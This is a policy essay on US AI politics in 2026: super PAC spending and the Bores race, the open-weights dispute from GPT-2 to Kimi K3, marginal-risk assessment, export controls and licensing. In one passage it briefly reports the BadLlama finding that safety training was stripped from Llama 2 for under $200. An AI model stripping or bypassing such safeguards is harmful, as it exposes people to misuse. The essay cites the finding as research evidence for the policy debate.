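Patashnik's conditions would not predict the rival network, Public First, which started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Much of its support comes from Anthropic, a developer that would bear the cost of frontier rules. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Citation Needed still names Anthropic as the network's chief funder and mentions critics who suspect the company of seeking rules that would help its business.

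Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's tracker, which draws on filings, showed in July that the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million. The rest may be in its nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $24.7 million and Public First's spent $20.8 million, a much smaller gap than in fundraising.

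By election day, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculates that $50.2 million of it went to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. A backlash backed by money for both parties is not simply partisan, unlike most of those Patashnik counted.

### The Bores race

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill, then ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the June primary. By Sataua's later figures, Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

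Bores lost, as the industry's opponents of state regulation had wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the attacks lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin has an interest in crediting the attacks, and Public First's $15 million presumably helped Bores too. Still, the seat would have gone to a supporter of the RAISE Act whichever of the two men won.

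### Did money predict the winners?

The table covers eight contests that were close or heavily fought. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means neither reports spending by that network.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Lasher |
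| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Graham (R), with an allied PAC | – | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
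| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Each network got the result it wanted in two contests out of five. In both contests where they spent against each other, the side with less money won. The share of each network's money that went to the winning side depends almost entirely on the Bores race. With that race included, 59% of Leading the Future's money in the table went to the winning side, compared with 5% of Public First's. Without it, the shares are 4% for Leading the Future and 32% for Public First.

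Party was a far better guide to who won. Democrats won all six general elections in the table in which they had a candidate, in a year when the party took control of both houses of Congress. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that also spent on AI, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Picking the Democrat every time is easier to recommend in hindsight, although midterm elections usually go against the president's party.

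Headline win rates are even less useful, because the donors choose where to spend. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future followed a similar plan, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finishing with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

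Selection can also make the money look less effective than it is, because a network that rushes to help allies in trouble will lose often even if its money wins some votes. South Carolina may be an example, though the money probably did harm there too, since Annie Andrews campaigned against "Data Center Darline" Graham. In other races, the advertising didn't test opinion on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted Chris Gober, who won the nomination, as a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI explicitly. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent nearly $20 million on the March primaries and mostly lost, according to Brown's (2026) *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

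Spending would have been a poor basis for forecasting these eight contests, but estimating its effect would require a comparison with similar races that had no AI money.

### Two backlashes with one name

The backlash in *Time*'s election report, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), was mainly against data centres. It met Patashnik's conditions among ordinary voters, but the fight over frontier rules has not. Data centres use land and water in particular towns, where residents can already organise through councils, local groups and sometimes a ballot. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. Organised resistance to frontier rules has instead come from a few rich donors, and there is little sign of a popular movement against safety testing.

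Backlash against AI and backlash against AI regulation push policy in opposite directions, so a report of an "AI backlash" is not evidence that opposition to regulation is growing. Sledge's analysis suggests that public anger weakened the industry's campaign. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

The theory predicts resistance to nearly every rule on frontier developers, because the companies concerned will always be few and rich, and the American system will always offer them somewhere to appeal. Motive, means and opening therefore can't explain why one bill dies and another passes with changes. Patashnik doesn't claim that they can, and he notes that a backlash often fails to reverse a policy and that the losers tend to keep fighting.

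He also warns that the mere threat of a backlash can make policymakers timid. Bores made the same complaint during his campaign, when he said that the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. If he was right, the spending kept some bills from being introduced or led sponsors to soften them beforehand, which election results can't reveal. This also complicates the comparison that would most weaken the case for the claimed pattern, because fear of opponents may have shaped even a mixed rule that met no organised opposition.

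## How has the argument over open weights moved since 2019?

The argument over open weights is the oldest of the AI disputes. It began in February 2019, without any government proposal, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. US officials have considered restricting open models several times since, and have backed away each time. The European Union and China have adopted rules that combine openness and control, so the best candidates for a hybrid settlement are outside the United States.

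### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version less than a tenth of the size in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

The pauses gave outside researchers time to study the risk. A team at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of text from models of different sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and an already public version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay had lost most of its purpose, because two graduate students from Brown University had rebuilt the full model in August with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

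Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making its research harder to check. In OpenAI's defence, nobody could have known beforehand how much harm the model would do, and the nine-month wait had little downside. But a developer can control the pace of release only while nobody else can build an equivalent model.

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. A volunteer group called EleutherAI built open substitutes, and in August 2022 the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A month later Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, urged the White House to act against such releases and listed export controls among the tools it could use. The White House did not take up her suggestion of export controls, which came before the worry about Chinese open models.

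### A leak, a letter and more openness

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the weights spread too widely for Meta to recall them. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising the company's weak protections against misuse and asking how it had assessed the risks. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2, which almost any company could use commercially for free.

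The senators had asked questions without proposing a rule, so Meta had nothing to bargain over. The episode therefore fails part (a) of the yardstick.

Evidence for the cautious side soon arrived. Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues describe removing that training from a mid-sized version for less than $200. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving auditors and researchers special access. This is probably the best case for caution, because they concede that openness is valuable and question only whether publishing the weights is the safest way to get that value.

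On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required reports from developers of very large models. It also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and report back within 270 days. The next day, on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla published a joint statement supporting openness. Its signatories, eventually more than 1,800, argued that outside scrutiny makes AI safer and that hurried regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Days later investors and founders led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Biden with similar concerns.

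This was the kind of new organised opposition that condition (b) requires, although the order did not restrict any open model. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* calls the dispute a litmus test and also raises the worry that regulating the commercial market could affect defence production.

### Marginal risk, the common ground of 2024

By early 2024 both sides had strong arguments and little data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people faced with this uncertainty tend to emphasise the benefits or risks in the area they already care about most. The marginal-risk argument offered a way to settle the dispute with evidence.

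Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their point was that an open model's risk is the harm it adds to what people can already do:

M = H(release) − H(no release)

M is the marginal risk and each H is the expected harm in that situation. Harm without the release is above zero because criminals can still use search engines, closed models and open models that are already published.

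Suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with its current tools, and a 3% chance if it also gets a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. A study that tested the group only with the model would report 3%, three times the risk the model adds.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for an assessment:

1. Name the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
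3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They applied the steps to published studies of misuse and found that most left some of them out. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, often showed that a model could supply dangerous information but did not check whether the internet supplied it too. An experiment by the RAND Corporation in the same year made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans from teams that used a language model alongside the internet and those from teams that had only the internet. The case against open image generators was stronger, since people were already using them to make sexual images of real people and of children.

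The argument helped supporters of openness by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. It also gave the cautious side agreement that a model could one day fail the test, and a reason for government to build the capacity to run that test.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that ran Biden's inquiry, adopted this reasoning. It asked for comments in February 2024. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap between the best closed models and the open ones that followed. In July the NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be justified. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and stay ready to act. This is close to an ideal mixture of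 both sides' positions, but it does not meet condition (c), which requires a rule, because it was advice to a president.

The argument also has two weaknesses, which became more important later. First, its answer depends on the baseline. Suppose five open models come out in turn and each adds one percentage point to the criminal group's chance of success. Each release looks minor compared with the model before it, but together they raise the chance from 2% to 7% compared with a world in which none were published. Second, because nobody can withdraw published weights, a policy of waiting for evidence may produce it too late to use.

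### Europe's exemption and its limits

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Act that would put duties on developers of large general models, whether or not they published the weights. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other open-source organisations responded with a joint paper asking for lighter treatment. Mistral, a French developer founded that April, also lobbied against the duties, and in November the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for such models.

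The final Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from providing technical documentation to regulators and information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrowed the meaning of open source. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or imposes extra terms on services with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

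This episode fits the yardstick better than any other in the dispute. A text drew new opposition, and each side can point to something it wanted in the resulting law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the exemption has lasted more than two years. However, the duties on general models began only in August 2025, so a strict reader could count from then. Ordinary bargaining could also explain the result, since Parliament and the member states had to agree on a joint text and would probably have compromised on some points even if no open-source developer had written to them.

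### The rule that spared open models

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule. Most of it was about which countries could buy how many advanced chips. It also placed the first American export controls on model weights, but only closed ones.

The controls on model weights started at 10^26 FLOPs of training computation, which no existing model had reached, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Published weights were exempt, and the threshold rose as open models improved. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, closed models trained with up to that much computation would also be exempt. The blog post *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such provisions made the controls largely symbolic. The Commerce Department said it exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing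 them outweighed the risks.

Just Security, a legal analysis site, gives the intense backlash against SB 1047 as another reason. Many open-source developers had opposed that bill. If Just Security is right, opposition to a state bill shaped a federal rule before anyone had organised against the rule itself. Both reasons could be true, and the published record can't show how much weight officials gave to each.

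CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that a model trained abroad on American-controlled chips fell under American export law unless its developer published the weights. As a side effect, this exemption gave countries facing limits on chips an incentive to publish, which would have put more capable models beyond anyone's control.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with other countries. Those complaints were mainly about chips, but the compromise on weights was part of the same rule and ended with it. The compromise therefore fails condition (d), even though nobody had campaigned against it.

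### From tolerance to promotion

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model. American officials could have treated it as a reason to restrict open models or to produce better ones. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration chose to promote American open models, arguing that they could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly, but asked a federal testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The administration thus kept the substance of the NTIA's advice, although Trump had revoked the order that produced it.

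The next month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added only a little to what existing open models could do in biology. OpenAI was applying the marginal-risk test to its own product. It had considered a similar question during its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when there was far less to measure.

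Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* defends openness on grounds of national interest, arguing that policies that hold back domestic open-weight developers are the greatest single threat to America's lead. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* replies, in effect, that governments, including those in Brussels and Beijing, were promoting openness while leaving most of the work of reducing its risks undone.

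### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The limited settlement of 2025 depended on open models trailing closed ones. On 13 June 2026, the day after the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM 5.2. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, it came within a percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched coding leaderboard.

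Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the model ranked third in overall intelligence on Artificial Analysis's tests and that access cost a third as much as access to Fable 5. It also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

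The security question was how well open models could hack, and the evidence was mixed. British and American government testers jointly found that Kimi K3 performed well below other frontier models. But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also estimated that month that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking skills. Withers had said that the lag might grow.

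Restrictions on closed models have increased the marginal risk of open ones. In 2024 anyone could use the strongest closed models, so an open model of similar strength added little risk. By 2026 companies were limiting access to their best hacking models. A criminal without that access gains much more from an equally capable open model, even if it arrives half a year later.

Some officials had wanted to act earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and drafted supply-chain rules against their open models. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted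 liability for breaches. Officials worried about harming innovation stopped all four, but some of them later left, and Kimi K3 revived the effort.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed laboratories, saying they wanted government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI denied taking part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

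The administration's public position was narrower. It accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation and open models but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List.

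### The letter of 24 July and Amodei's reply

Supporters of open weights published a letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the next day, including OpenAI. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 by 28 July, including Google. Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270, including Amazon.

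The letter's text stayed the same as more signatories joined, so OpenAI and Google signed a warning that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe and creates single points of failure. They gave up little by signing, though, because the letter asked for no rule that would affect their own products.

The signatories admitted that open weights carry real risks, including that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable tools that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. They also argued that open models let customers keep their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that if AI becomes essential to ordinary life, open weights could decide whether people live like independent farmers or like a company's serfs.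 It also concedes that open weights make it impossible to keep criminals from using the models.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He gave practical reasons against one. He worried most about an authoritarian government using powerful AI for military dominance or repression, but such a government could train a model in secret and never publish it. He worried next about criminals, who were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and so would ignore a rule written for such businesses.

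He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, and endorsed their call for targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation. He rejected their claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

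The reply did not persuade those who thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Sacks among the accusers. To them, mandatory testing looks like an indirect ban, and their argument is strong. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, watch for suspicious users and try again. The developer of an open model can do none of this after release, and testers have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass the same test that an open model of identical ability fails.

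Amodei answered that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research on training methods that might make them safer. That is a fair reply if the tests are good and the standard is known in advance, but it works less well for foreign models. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China. Without China, an American testing rule could either bind only American open models or ban untested Chinese models from American businesses, and Amodei had just called such a ban useless.

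### What Washington did

Early in August the White House completed a framework for voluntary testing of closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it does not plan to publish the document, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a boost the administration probably did not want.

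Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had still not put the Chinese open-weight laboratories on the Entity List. The pressure took other forms, including bans on government purchases and Anthropic's new technical defences against distillation. Uren's near-certain prediction in July had not come true, though it had been a reasonable reading of what officials were saying.

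The letter may not explain the outcome, because Kratsios had defended open models in the same week, before or as it appeared. The episode also fits the backlash-and-compromise pattern poorly, and is closer to a case of opponents defeating a proposal before anyone formally made it. Opposition was new, organised and very large, but its target was a set of leaked ideas with no published text, and no rule on open weights followed.

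### China's own turn

On 7 July Reuters reported that China was also considering export controls on its models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares this to Washington's June controls and describes a conflict between China's interest in spreading its models and its fear of their hacking abilities. The commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS reports that the options included barring public release. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, regulators discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while letting overseas customers use the models as a service.

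On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Many took this as a decision in favour of openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for security and controllability, a pairing that runs through Chinese law on AI, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

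In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) thought Beijing was moving toward a policy under which basic models would stay free to publish, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. They argue that Beijing would not close every model because open ones partly make up for China's shortage of computing power, give its chipmakers something to design for, and benefit from the lack of any American legal tool against published weights.

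The draft controls of 16 October broadly match that outline and cover 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, says that China would prohibit exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Less sensitive technologies would need an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that use through websites, apps and programming interfaces would stay unrestricted, exports of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls.

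That last exemption resembles the American one of January 2025, but it may protect much less. The American rule did not control published weights, so a developer could escape it by publishing. The Chinese draft exempts technology already in the public domain, which does not obviously cover an unreleased model. In practice, Chinese developers also seem to need to register before they publish. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

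CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights and examines what it would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Foreign companies that built products on Chinese models because nobody could take them away still have the versions they downloaded, but they can be less sure of getting the next one.

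Open-weight releases have continued so far. In November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until final rules replace the interim ones.

China's draft fits the claimed pattern poorly because it mixes openness and control without any public campaign against it. Companies may well have objected in private, since the ministry consulted them, but the government wanted both growth and security and reached a mixed position largely through its own deliberation. If the final rules keep that mixture, they will be a small piece of evidence that mixed rules can arise without a backlash.

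### The compromises on offer

Several proposals now try to give each side part of what it wants. They differ in where they apply control.

| Proposal | For the cautious side | For the open side | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Review or testing of the most capable models | Free publication below the line | Law in the EU, draft in China, no federal rule in the US |
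| Safe harbour | Developers must meet set safety conditions | Protection from liability for what others do with the weights | Proposal only |
| Controls on hosting | Cloud companies must vet or refuse risky models | Publication and private use stay legal | US order considered and dropped in 2025 |
| Controls on compute | Rivals get fewer advanced chips | Published weights stay legal | US rules in force, and tighter since November |
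| Licensing with free-speech safeguards | Permission needed before publication | Quick decisions and access to a court | Proposal only |

Tiered release has made the most progress, and Europe and China arrived at it separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the general case that risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not ideology or commercial pressure, should decide how open a model is. This approach depends on where the line is drawn and who does the measuring. CNAS warns that a model that clears a badly drawn line will spread worldwide.

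A safe harbour, which the Manhattan Institute favours, is appealing because it protects developers only if they meet certain conditions. A company could accept testing without taking on unlimited responsibility for what strangers do with its models. The conditions would have to be demanding enough to justify the protection, but not so demanding that small developers could not meet them.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting would be one, because the largest models need expensive computers and most people therefore use them through a cloud company. But a serious criminal or a foreign state could rent or buy its own machines, and a rule aimed at American cloud companies would mostly affect their law-abiding customers. Amodei objects to a ban for the same reason.

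Controls on compute are the only item on the list that Washington has strengthened. Since 19 November, companies have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule makes the next Chinese open model harder to train but does not affect those already published. Amodei had asked for action against such workarounds, but the rule is hardly a settlement between the two sides, since supporters of open weights got nothing they had asked for.

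A law requiring a license to publish weights would face a constitutional problem in the United States. Courts are very suspicious of any requirement to get permission before speaking, and in the 1990s some judges extended that protection to computer source code. A licensing law would stand a better chance if officials had to decide within days, applicants could go quickly to a judge, and the government carried the burden of proof. It is harder to say whether weights count as speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers for an idea. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks the more basic question of whether anyone could enforce a ban on open weights, given that copies of existing models are already on computers all over the world.

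## Why did licensing lose support and then return?

A law requiring permission to publish weights would be one form of licensing. In 2023, some of the companies that would have needed licences supported licensing in general. Within two years, few people in Washington defended it. In June 2026, the US administration had just disclaimed licensing in writing when it told an American company that foreigners could not use two of its models without a licence.

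### What Altman and the senators proposed

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above some level of capability, with the power to revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He did not want the rules to burden small companies or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, also favoured an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and to build on existing agencies.

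That September the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, set out a bipartisan framework for a law, which Blumenthal's office published. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit the developers.

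Licensing under the two senators' framework was probably closer to issuing an airline's operating certificate than to approving a medicine, the usual comparison. A drug regulator decides from trial results whether a drug is good enough to sell, whereas a developer would qualify under the framework by running a testing programme. The senators named no result that a model had to achieve.

The main argument for licensing is that it applies before any harm occurs. Courts can punish a company after a disaster, but that is little use if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. A developer also knows far more about its model than any outsider does, and has commercial reasons to release it quickly. A licensing rule makes it show its evidence before release. The rule also binds its rivals, so a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one, and the threat of losing a licence can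 deter a rich company that might ignore a fine.

### Three objections

Critics soon used Altman's support as an argument against licensing. OpenAI led the market, and they suspected it of wanting rules that it could afford to follow and newcomers could not. They called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator ends up serving the industry. Blumenthal and Hawley had anticipated part of the problem by proposing strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Such rules can stop officials from seeking jobs at OpenAI while they regulate it, but in 2023 most people able to judge frontier models worked for the companies that built them, so a new regulator would have had to learn its methods from the companies applying for licenses.

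Open developers complained instead that the proposed conditions suited a company that keeps its model on its own computers. Someone who has published weights can't see how strangers use them and may never hear about a harmful incident. In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would also fail to achieve its purpose, because the cost of training keeps falling and unlicensed developers would soon build equivalent models. They also thought it would concentrate the market in a few models, so that a flaw in one would spread widely.

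Finally, nobody could say what a model had to do to pass. Without a standard, an official can approve everything or refuse whatever seems alarming at the time. Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that good tests often come after a regulator gains the power to demand evidence. Even so, companies would be subject to officials' discretion while the tests were developed, as one company was in 2026.

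### Promises, then reports

In July 2023 the White House acted without waiting for Congress. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would test models before release with outside experts taking part, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. The promises themselves set no penalty for breaking them.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOPs had to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. They did not need permission to release a model, and a bad test result would not by itself have blocked a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly,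 but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

Mozilla's statement and the Andreessen Horowitz letter can't explain why Biden chose mandatory reporting over licensing, because both came after he signed the executive order. Although the choice looks like a settlement between the two sides, the dates don't support the claimed pattern of backlash followed by compromise. A simpler explanation is that a president probably could not have set up a general licensing system without a new law, and Congress was not close to passing one.

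The order also failed condition (d) of the yardstick. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Two hearings, two years apart

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the 2023 hearing with the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025. In 2023 senators and witnesses discussed new agencies, licences and audits, and some were open to following European rules. At the 2025 hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry, and many senators treated beating China as the main aim. Altman testified at both hearings, and in 2025 he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

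R Street, which favours light regulation, attributes part of the change among technology executives to the new tone at the White House. That seems right, and Chinese competition must have helped, since DeepSeek had released R1 in January. Campaign money is a poor explanation because Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, started three months after Altman changed his position.

The contrast between the hearings probably overstates how many senators changed their minds, because the hearings took place in different committees and Republicans had won the Senate in between. The committee chairs and the White House no longer supported licensing, but Blumenthal and Hawley still did. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme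 before release. Around the same time Biometric Update, a trade news site, described a "nascent consensus" that testing and transparency for frontier models could not be optional.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Licensing returned because of the capabilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release and at first made available to only a few organisations. According to the consultancy EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements on 5 May under which several developers would voluntarily let it see new models before release. The White House was also drafting an executive order.

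Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR Group, 2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed version allowed 30, which gave them almost four fifths of the cut they wanted.

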